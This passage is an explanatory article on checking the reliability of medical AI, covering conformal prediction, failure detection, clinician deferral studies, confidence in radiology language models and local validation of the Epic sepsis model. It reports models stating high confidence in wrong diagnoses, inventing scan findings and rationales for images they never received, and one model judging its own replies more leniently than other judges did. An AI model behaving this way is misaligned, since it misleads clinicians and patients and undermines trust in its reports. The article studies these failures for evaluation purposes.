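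The method assumes that the new patient resembles the calibration cases. Those cases included no knees, so the knee X-ray that scored 84% for tuberculosis would get the set "tuberculosis", with no sign of an error.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) stresses that an unlucky draw can lead to poor coverage, where coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the truth. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the true coverage with 1,000 calibration cases is typically between 88% and 92%. For 99 cases, their formula gives a range of roughly 83% to 95%. A hospital usually has only one calibration set and can't tell from it whether the draw was lucky.

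The guarantee doesn't apply to the single-diagnosis sets on their own, so Mehrtens and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to accept those sets and send all the others to a clinician. They found several publications that do something similar. With two possible diagnoses, a system reaches 90% coverage if 80% of patients get only the correct one, 10% get both and 10% get only the wrong one. It also reaches 90% if 90% of patients get both and 10% get only the wrong one, but then every single-diagnosis set is wrong.

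One recommendation is to choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee on the accuracy of the answers above it. This can require many more calibration cases than setting a threshold without one. On one set of tissue images, 1,000 calibration cases were too few to guarantee any further gain in accuracy once the system had rejected about 40% of the images, but 10,000 were enough.

### Why the average can leave out the ill

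A screening programme with 10,000 participants, 5% of whom are ill, can meet a 90% target while missing most of the ill participants.

| | People | Set contains the truth, one cut-off | Set contains the truth, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 9,500 | 8,850 (93%) | 8,550 (90%) |
| Ill | 500 | 150 (30%) | 450 (90%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |

With a single cut-off, healthy people make up most of the calibration cases and largely determine where it falls. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) describes this problem for drug candidates, but notes that it requires only a rare class that the model handles less well, as is normal in screening. Mehrtens and colleagues found the same problem in a collection of images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target only because coverage of harmless moles exceeded it, while coverage of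 melanoma and the five other conditions fell short.

The repair is to calibrate each class separately, an approach also known as Mondrian conformal prediction. The hospital sorts the nonconformity scores of its ill calibration cases and takes a cut-off from them, then does the same for the healthy ones. It tests "ill" against the cut-off for the ill and "healthy" against the cut-off for the healthy. As *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets out for two classes, the guarantee then holds for each:

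P(set contains y, if the truth is y) ≥ 1 − α, for y = ill and for y = healthy

Here α is the accepted error rate.

Suppose the shared cut-off is 0.4, and the separate cut-offs are 0.85 for the ill and 0.35 for the healthy. A woman has a disease score of 0.2, so her nonconformity score is 0.8 for "ill" and 0.2 for "healthy". Only "healthy" falls below the shared cut-off, so it is the only answer in her set. Both answers fall below their separate cut-offs, so her set contains both and a clinician reads her X-ray. Using separate cut-offs therefore finds more of the ill by sending more people to a clinician.

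A clinician still can't tell from it how far to trust a particular answer. In the table, 950 healthy people get a set that leaves out "healthy", and with these cut-offs that set contains only "ill". Even if all 450 ill people with correct sets also got "ill" alone, about two-thirds of the "ill"-only answers would be false alarms.

Separate cut-offs also need enough cases of each kind. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), on predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, shows how they fail in very small groups. With four calibration cases and a 10% error rate, the formula sets the cut-off at the fifth smallest score, which doesn't exist. Software that uses the largest of the four instead gives an average coverage of only 80%. The same problem arises for patient groups defined by age, sex or skin colour, and gets worse when these are combined. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital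 with enough data for all these groups might do better to use it to improve the model.

A change in the patients or the equipment can also break the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics and tested them on images from two others, where coverage fell below the target. Changing only the proportion of tumour images had a similar effect. In the screening example, if the share of ill people rose from 5% to 20%, coverage with a single cut-off would drop from 90% to about 80%. Separate cut-offs would keep it at 90% if only the disease rate had changed, which prevalence correction also assumes. After a change of scanner, the hospital would need new calibration cases. In Mehrtens and colleagues' experiment, recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage.

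### How well failure detection works on medical images

Conformal prediction is only as informative as the scores it starts from, so researchers are still looking for better signs that an answer is wrong. Failure detection covers any method that looks for such signs without knowing the correct answer. Much of the recent work is on segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. Researchers usually measure an outline's quality by the Dice score, which is twice the volume it shares with an expert's outline, divided by the sum of the two volumes.

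To find unstable chest X-rays, Shu and colleagues rotated each image by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and measured how far this moved the image's representation in a separate network, RAD-DINO. The method needs no diagnoses, so a hospital could run it on new patients. The diagnostic models missed more disease in the least stable quarter of images. The gap remained after the researchers matched the disease rates, so it was not caused by disease being rarer in that quarter.

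The finding is less clear as evidence of overconfidence. When the model built on RAD-DINO checked for a collapsed lung, its average confidence for healthy patients was 0.77 in the most stable quarter of images and 0.90 in the least stable quarter. For patients with a collapsed lung, it fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.78. The high average confidence in the least stable quarter therefore came mostly from healthy patients, for whom a confident negative is correct. The AUC was also higher in that quarter, so a lower threshold for unstable images might find many of the missed cases. The researchers suggest this and sending unstable images to a clinician, but they don't report how much either would reduce errors.

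In *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, Le, Tran and Nguyen (2026) tested a different kind of change on scans of glioma, a type of brain tumour. The average level and spread of each feature inside a network partly reflect how the scanner produced the image. The researchers replaced these values with those from four training scans and measured how much the tumour outline changed. A large change suggests that the outline depends on the scanner as well as the tumour.

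Networks were trained on each of two collections, and each network was tested on both, which gave four settings. The worst fifth of outlines in each setting counted as failures. The table gives averages over the four settings.

| Sign of failure | Networks needed | AUC | Failures caught if clinicians review 20% of scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the output | 1 | 0.836 | 56% |
| Changes after altering the input image | 1 | 0.863 | 65% |
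| Disagreement in an ensemble | 3 | 0.872 | 65% |
| Changes after replacing the context | 1 | 0.873 | 64% |
| Context and output uncertainty combined | 1 | 0.891 | 67% |

Choosing scans at random would catch 20% of the failures, and a perfect detector would catch all of them. The best method missed a third. The differences between the better methods are small compared with the uncertainty in each setting. The researchers chose the winning combination using this same benchmark, so it needs an independent test. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the replaced values carry information about the disease as well as the scanner. The results broadly agree with *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), a larger comparison in which ensemble disagreement was the most reliable sign of failure overall.

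Another approach examines the network's internal activity. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, used sparse autoencoders, which break this activity down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some features corresponded to recognisable things, such as a region of the prostate or a tumour. When the network outlined a tumour badly, fewer features were active and their activity was weaker. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise failures from this pattern.

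They trained the classifier on one collection of prostate scans and tested it on 158 scans from another. Its AUC was 0.736, while measures based on the network's output ranged from 0.480 to 0.531, about as good as guessing. The classifier did clearly better, but the comparison favours it because it was trained on labelled failures and the output measures were not. The researchers did not compare it with an ensemble. The classifier also raises many false alarms. If the measure they report is defined in the usual way, a threshold that catches 95% of the failures would also flag 64% of the good outlines. Ma and colleagues had to train a new set of autoencoders for each type of cancer.

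### Errors that stay invisible

All these methods depend on signs that an answer may be wrong: lower confidence, disagreement within the ensemble, an answer that changes when the image is altered, or an unfamiliar image. They cannot detect an error that shows none of these signs. In one kidney tumour case in the 2024 benchmark, the members of the ensemble agreed on the wrong region, so the method that worked best overall missed the error.

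Shortcuts tend to produce confident errors. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists sources of shortcuts such as scanner artefacts and hospital workflows. These affect the training data, so every network in an ensemble can learn the same shortcut. Rotating an X-ray leaves a chest drain in the image, so a network can still rely on it. Heat maps don't reliably reveal these errors either.

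The failure can be complete, as with the invented rule that recognises hospital A by its X-ray machines. If ten networks learned this rule, they would all give A's patients the same score of 0.02 after A changed its machines. The new images would look familiar because they resemble those from B in the training data. Unless the hospital collected new calibration cases, conformal prediction would return "healthy" for everyone, and the system would send none of the 300 ill patients to a clinician.

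Replacing the context might expose a shortcut that depends on the scanner, because it changes the values in which scanner differences appear. However, Le and colleagues did not test it on known shortcuts, and it could not help with the asthma patients in the pneumonia example, because their recorded outcomes agreed with the model's prediction. Failure detection therefore can't replace the earlier search for shortcuts. To find stable errors, a hospital also has to give an independent test to some patients for whom the system reports a confident answer.

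### What clinicians do when the model defers

Researchers often use simulations to estimate the benefit of a system withholding its wrong answers. They collect decisions that doctors made without AI and assume the doctors would decide the same way whenever the model deferred to them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption in an online experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

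The clinicians read cases based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. For each condition, the clinicians estimated how likely it was and decided whether to give the usual treatment, which was antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. A model trained on X-rays and patient records supplied a score from 0 to 100 for each condition.

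Every clinician did three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's scores. For the other 134, the system withheld scores that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians had to confirm before continuing that a deferral meant the model might or might not have rated the condition as present. The table covers only decisions where the model's advice was mostly wrong.

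| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Conditions wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Withholding the advice brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI. But clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong advice, and significantly more than without AI. A simulation would have predicted that they would miss 31%, but they missed 42%. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

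The evidence for this effect is good but not conclusive. The researchers had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and by that measure withholding the advice worked almost completely. Missed diagnoses rose along with missed treatments, but that rise was not statistically significant, and neither was the overall shortfall in treatment accuracy (55% against 62%). The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. An online survey also lacks the pressures of a ward and the chance to examine the patient.

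Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may take a deferral to mean that the condition is absent, even after they have confirmed that it doesn't mean this. Another possible explanation is that the scores still on the screen draw attention to the other conditions. If the model gives a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia, heart failure would come to mind more easily.

Experience with such tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used one in practice, the share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI. Among the 78 who had, it was only 2 points higher. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. The researchers think formal training might reduce the problem. A hospital can check for this problem by counting missed treatments among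 deferred cases, since they may not be apparent from overall accuracy.

The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage it would not have in a hospital, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They hid 28 of the 135 scores, and only about one in ten of the hidden scores was correct. A real system has to estimate which scores are wrong, so it will leave some wrong advice on the screen and withhold more of the correct advice. Both mistakes matter because, in this study, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62% to 50%, while mostly correct advice raised it from 76% to 81%.

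## Checking diagnoses that language models give in words

A classifier returns a score for each possible answer, which a hospital can compare with outcomes, rescale and apply a threshold to. Language models reply in sentences instead. Datta, Kondaveeti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that clinicians and patients increasingly use consumer chatbots to interpret medical images. Chatbots that accept images run on vision-language models. One reply may contain a diagnosis, a description of the scan, an explanation and a reference, any of which can be false, and the wording usually sounds confident. If the user asks how sure the model is, the model generates a number the same way it generates the rest of its reply, by predicting likely text.

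### Three kinds of confidence

Stated confidence is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is of an answer. Researchers check its calibration as they would for any other score. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues did this in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), using 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 stated 81% confidence on average and was right 83% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 91% confidence and was right 78% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged 99% and was right half the time. Because calibration varies this much between models, a stated confidence of 90% means little until someone has tested the model that gave it.

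Token probability comes from the model's internal calculations. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and softmax gives each possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. For a longer answer, software can average the probabilities of all the tokens, but a correct diagnosis may get a low figure only because it can be phrased in many ways. Some suppliers don't disclose these probabilities, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5.

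A model's stated confidence can differ widely from the token probability of its answer. In a version of the test where none of the medical answers offered was correct, LLaMA-3 stated 97% confidence on average, but the average token probability of its chosen answer was 28%, barely above the 25% expected if all four options were equally likely. For GPT-4o, the two figures were close, at 86% and 88%.

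Agreement is the extent to which a model gives the same answer when someone asks the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in how it picks each token. A common formula is

agreement = 1 − [−Σ p_k ln(p_k)] / ln(K)

where p_k is the share of runs that gave answer k and K is the number of options. If all the runs agree, the result is 1. With four options and 20 runs, it is 0.86 if one run differs and 0.77 if two runs differ in the same way. For free text, software first has to group answers that mean the same thing. Agreement needs no access to the model's internals, but a model can also repeat the same mistake every time.

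*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares several confidence measures on five open vision-language models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The table shows the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones on three sets of questions about medical images.

| Measure | SLAKE (mainly radiology) | GMAI-MMBench (many specialties) | PATH-VQA (pathology) |
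|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states, from 0 to 100 | 0.632 | 0.557 | 0.573 |
| Token probability that its own answer is correct | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.561 |
| Uncertainty averaged over the answer's tokens | 0.658 | 0.625 | 0.653 |

The averaged token measure did best on all three, but none of the measures finds errors well. Han, Shin and colleagues note in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* that there is still no established method for assessing a language model's confidence.

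### RadLE 2.0

RadLE 2.0, which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in July 2026, tests whether models leave a diagnosis to a person when they should. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the laboratory gave 200 radiology cases to 16 models and compared them with a panel of radiologists. The models had to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A correct diagnosis with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

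The maximum was 2,000 points, or 10 per case. Suppose two models each diagnose 120 cases correctly and give every diagnosis with full confidence. The first gets the other 80 wrong, so it scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. The second answers "I don't know" for 60 of those 80 and gets 20 wrong, so it scores 1,200 − 200 = 1,000. Both have a raw accuracy of 60%.

On the main score, the radiologists got 988.7 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, got 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, nearly equal to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing uncertain cases to a person. Open-weight models and models trained specifically for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. The research team says several models would have scored much better if they had guessed less.

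The ranking depends partly on the size of the penalty. Under RadLE's rules, a fully confident guess gains points on average if it is more likely right than wrong. In a clinic, a confident misdiagnosis may do much more harm than a correct diagnosis does good. If each wrong answer lost 30 points, the first model in the example would score −1,200 and the second 600. The laboratory has announced a full paper, and the results are preliminary until other researchers can examine it. Even the radiologists earned less than half the points, which suggests the cases were harder than routine work.

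Models are improving quickly on such cases. The first version of the test, from September 2025, had 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% of them right, trainees 45% and GPT-5, then the best model, 30%. Two months later, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, reported 51% for the new Gemini model on the same cases. Morton, in *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day*, describes an earlier study, from August 2025, in which the best model matched expert radiologists on questions from a large radiology conference. Accuracy figures can therefore be out of date within months, but in RadLE 2.0 the confident errors remained even when accuracy was close to the experts'.

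### When accuracy and safety diverge

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement between repeated answers warns of dangerous mistakes. The researchers gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm or delay if a doctor acted on them. The researchers call choosing one of these options a high-risk error.

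The models made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions when given only the question. Agreement averaged 0.95 for correct answers and 0.88 for high-risk errors. About two-thirds of the high-risk errors had an agreement of at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have missed them.

The researchers then varied what the models received along with the question. The figures in the table are percentages of all questions, averaged over the 34 models.

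| Extra material | Correct | High-risk errors | High-risk errors with agreement of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Results of a single search of a radiology reference site | 76.0 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
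| As many retrieved passages as the model can take | 74.0 | 10.6 | 6.0 |

The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so the second row is an upper limit that no hospital could reach in practice. The two searches are more realistic. A hospital that chose between them by accuracy would pick the multi-step search, even though the single search led to fewer high-risk errors and fewer confident ones. Compared with no extra material, the multi-step search increased confident high-risk errors in 18 of the 34 models and reduced them in 14. A hospital therefore has to test the whole system it plans to use, including the search, and count dangerous errors separately from harmless ones.

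A fixed set of questions may also miss some weaknesses. MCML (2026), a research institute in Munich, presents dynamic red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke errors, as a way to find them.

### When information is missing

A safe system should detect when it lacks the information to answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues set out to test this, but they left the clinical details in the questions. In one experiment they added warnings that some information might be incomplete. Accuracy and stated confidence changed little, which they interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But the warnings removed no information and the models were right about as often as before, so calibrated confidence should hardly have changed either.

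The other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence above 0.8 on only 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 83% for LLaMA-3. The replacement option is questionable, because the question still contained enough information to work out the answer, even though that answer was no longer on the list.

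In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models and a more accurate option, "None of the other answers is correct". Afrasyab also told the models in the instructions that such an option might be right. On questions from the same exam collection, the four models still picked a wrong medical answer in 25% to 41% of cases, compared with more than 60% for each of the five models in the earlier study. The newer models and the clearer option may both have contributed to the lower error rates.

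In his main experiment, Afrasyab took 50 medical conversations between users and a chatbot and deleted the second half of the user's last message. The models should have pointed out the gap, hedged or asked a question. Each model's replies were graded by AI judges from the other three companies. By their grading, Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if nothing were missing in 8% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 21%, GPT-5.5 in 30% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%.

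The study is small and some of the cuts were crude. Of 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab checked, 24 broke off mid-word, an obvious clue that something is missing, and 14 could still be answered. The ranking was broadly similar among the messages he judged to lack essential clinical information.

### Can one model check another?

Afrasyab's experiment also shows the limits of automated checking. When GPT-5.5 graded its own replies, it found unjustified confidence in 14% of them, while the other companies' models found it in 30%. Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One accepted 52% as suitably cautious and the other 70%, while the four AI judges accepted between 66% and 84%. Of the 31 replies that all four AI judges accepted, the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter.

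AI judges may be more reliable when they have the correct answer to compare with. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used such a judge to grade free-text answers, and it agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of a sample. The annotator was not a medical expert, and the task was mostly to recognise when two phrases mean the same thing. This makes such a judge useful for scoring a benchmark, but a doctor with a new patient has no correct answer to give it.

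### Answering without the image

A vision-language model can answer a question about an image even when the image is missing or has no influence on the answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, selected 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, while guessing would get 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar results. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the images, as a doctor would want, so it got only 3.4% right.

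The answer options explain much of this success. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with unrelated ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image dropped to 20%, the level of guessing. With the image, it rose to 90.9%, because the wrong options were now easy to rule out. The models may have learned which diagnoses tend to appear together in such lists, or may have seen some of the questions in training.

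Models can also invent findings for an image they have not received. Gu and colleagues give examples in which GPT-5, asked to explain its answer, wrote a convincing rationale based on such findings. A detailed description of a scan therefore does not prove that the model used the scan.

The models do use images. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' experiments, replacing the image with a black one removed 61% of the correct answers. The researchers also swapped medical images for unrelated photographs and looked for answers that stayed the same. Of the nine confidence measures they tested, only the model's token probability that its own answer was correct was clearly lower for those answers. Four of the other measures came from small networks trained to predict errors from the models' internal activity, and none of these was lower.

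### How much reading could a model take over?

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also estimated how many answers a hospital could accept without review. They used questions with known answers to set confidence thresholds that would, with 95% probability, keep the error rate among accepted answers to new questions of the same kind below a chosen limit.

With errors limited to 20%, the best confidence measure let the hospital accept 11.5% of answers on SLAKE, pooled over the five models. The researchers then instead used half of 1,000 labelled questions to train a new error-predicting network and the other half to set the threshold, which raised the share to 37.6%. For pathology images, the share rose from zero to 11.4%, but this took 2,500 labelled questions.

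A hospital would normally use only one model, and the best one did considerably better. With an error limit of 20%, it could answer about 700 of 1,000 SLAKE questions without review, and up to 140 of those answers could be wrong. With a limit of 10%, it could answer about 270. With a limit of 5%, none of the models could answer any questions without review.

These figures are for fairly small open models, which averaged 61% correct on SLAKE. Larger models may do better. The limits are illustrations, not clinical standards. The new questions were about the same images as the labelled ones, and allowing for this reduced the pooled figure from 37.6% to 30.6%. A simpler rule, accepting every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8, needs no labelled questions, but its error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers.

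The error-predicting networks partly learn which questions are easy. A program given only the text of the question, without the image or the answer, predicted whether the models would be right on SLAKE with an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the best of the original nine confidence measures. Such a program could help decide which types of question to give the model, but it can't detect that the model has misread a particular scan.

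Training can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* describes ConRad, a method that rewards a model according to the logarithmic scoring rule. If the model states confidence c, it gets ln(c) points for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model that is right 70% of the time averages −0.61 points if it states 0.7 and −1.39 if it states 0.99, so overstating its confidence lowers its score. The paper reports much better calibration, and confidence scores for whole reports that matched clinicians' judgment well. A hospital could use these scores to direct radiologists to doubtful sentences, which is less risky than accepting reports unread.

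### Do reasoning models still "only detect patterns"?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one appendicitis case from the first RadLE test, GPT-5 went back and forth between several wrong diagnoses, while Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described the inflammation around it, ruled out five similar conditions and gave the right answer. This is a single case that the researchers chose to illustrate an improvement, and the written steps may not be how the model reached its answer, even though they look like a radiologist's reasoning. Gu and colleagues found confident explanations with faulty logic, and correct answers with invented reasoning.

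The claim that a model is "only detecting patterns" is too strong if it means that the model ignores the evidence about the patient. In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a different answer option. A model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and got almost every question wrong, while one that relied fully on them should have done about as well as before. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, so it seems to have used the images but not consistently, although part of the drop may be because some of the new images were harder to read.

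If the phrase means that the models don't understand how diseases cause symptoms, these tests can't show whether that is true. They measure only answers, and a model could reach the same answers through causal reasoning or through associations learned from text. A doctor doesn't need to know which it was to use the output safely. Written reasoning has a practical advantage over a bare score because it contains claims that a person can check, such as that the appendix on a scan is swollen.

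### Checking a single answer

The first check is whether the model used the image. The user asks the same question in a new conversation without the image, and then with an unrelated image. If the diagnosis stays the same, it probably came from the text and shouldn't count as evidence from the scan. Researchers have tested this method on large sets of questions, mainly to learn about the models. It doesn't detect wrong answers well. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' data, answers that stayed the same when the image changed were only 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the others.

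Next, the user opens every source the model cites and checks that it exists, supports the claim and applies to this patient. Checking that a source exists is not enough, because the models in Wind and colleagues' study still made high-risk errors on about a tenth of questions even when given passages from a real reference site. The study supplied those passages, so it shows how much good evidence helps a model but not how many errors a doctor would catch by reading the sources.

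The user can then ask which finding would refute the diagnosis and look for it in the patient or on the scan. For appendicitis, a clearly normal appendix would count strongly against it. The user has to check personally, because a model that reports findings that aren't there can also wrongly report that a finding is absent. Asking this question turns a general impression into a specific claim that can be wrong, but none of the experiments described here measured how many errors it catches.

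The last step is to compare the answer with an independent reading. Asking the same model again adds little. When Wind and colleagues took the most common of up to 20 repeated answers, accuracy and high-risk errors changed by less than one percentage point. Different models also share some mistakes. A majority vote of three large models, given no extra material, was wrong on 14.5% of questions, and on about half of those questions all three chose the same wrong option. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the model's answer is less likely to share its mistakes, but the radiologists in the first RadLE test still got 17% of the cases wrong. If the two readings disagree, the patient needs another test or a third reader.

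## Testing the system on local patients, before use and during it

A hospital can look for shortcuts, check the scores and decide which cases a person must read, and still not know how the whole system will perform on its own patients. It can't learn this from regulatory approval either. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports on a search for trials of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness.

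Many hospitals don't do their own tests. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals*. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested their accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use medical record software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that predicts sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, the company built the first version from more than 400,000 patient visits and stays in three health systems. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model by 2021, when University of Michigan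 researchers published what they described as its first independent validation.

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents. At the hospital's threshold, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors had already treated most of the patients it correctly flagged, and only 183 of them, 7% of all sepsis cases, had not received antibiotics in time.

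Epic replied in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that their threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would miss more than 67% of cases and could not improve the AUC.

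Much of the gap came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. A model fitted to these labels learns to recognise patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal agencies and left out scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Because the two groups defined the onset of sepsis differently, Singh doesn't call Epic's analysis wrong.

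A later study supports his explanation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the first version's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train further on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had done this. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

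| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but about three-quarters or more of its alarms were still false. The thresholds also differed so much between sites that one hospital can't safely copy another's. The model would have missed more of Michigan's cases at Emory's threshold.

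The last row of the table concerns patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count. The researchers excluded them because the model can't give reliable scores in that hour without one. Classifying these patients as missed would lower the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

### Deciding on the use and the stopping rules

A hospital can guard against such surprises by testing in stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out a similar order, with a randomised trial before routine use. The stopping rules below are examples, and each hospital has to set its own numbers for them before it sees any results.

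| Step | Who does it | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the use and the cost of each error | The head of the department, with the staff who will receive the output | Nobody can name a decision that the score would change |
| Test on past local patients | Data analysts, with clinicians who label the cases | The model misses more disease than the written limit, or has no net benefit |
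| Silent trial | Analysts and IT staff, with clinicians who can't see the scores | Inputs are often missing, or there are more alerts than staff could answer |
| Limited use | One ward or clinic, under a named clinician | Staff miss or delay more diagnoses than before |
| Monitoring | A named owner with authority to switch the system off | Inputs or alerts leave their normal range, or the supplier changes the model |

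For the first step, *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) recommends defining who will receive the output, when the model will run, what information it will have, what action will follow and how staff will handle errors. The dispute over Epic's threshold arose partly because a rapid response team and a ward doctor need different settings.

The consequences of errors then determine the threshold, as with the ovarian tumour model. If the department would accept 19 unnecessary bedside reviews to find one patient with sepsis, the threshold is a risk of 5%. The threshold would be higher for a course of strong antibiotics.

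### Labelling cases independently of the model

The hospital next runs the model on past patients whose diagnoses staff can establish. Patients treated before the hospital installed any such model are best, because no alert can have influenced their care. The analysts should give the model only information that was in the record at the time of each prediction. Including a blood result that arrived two hours later would be data leakage.

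The clinicians who label the cases need a written definition of the disease and its onset. They should not see the score or any notes that mention it. For uncertain diagnoses, two clinicians can label each case separately and a third can settle disagreements. The clinicians also have to label some patients with low scores.

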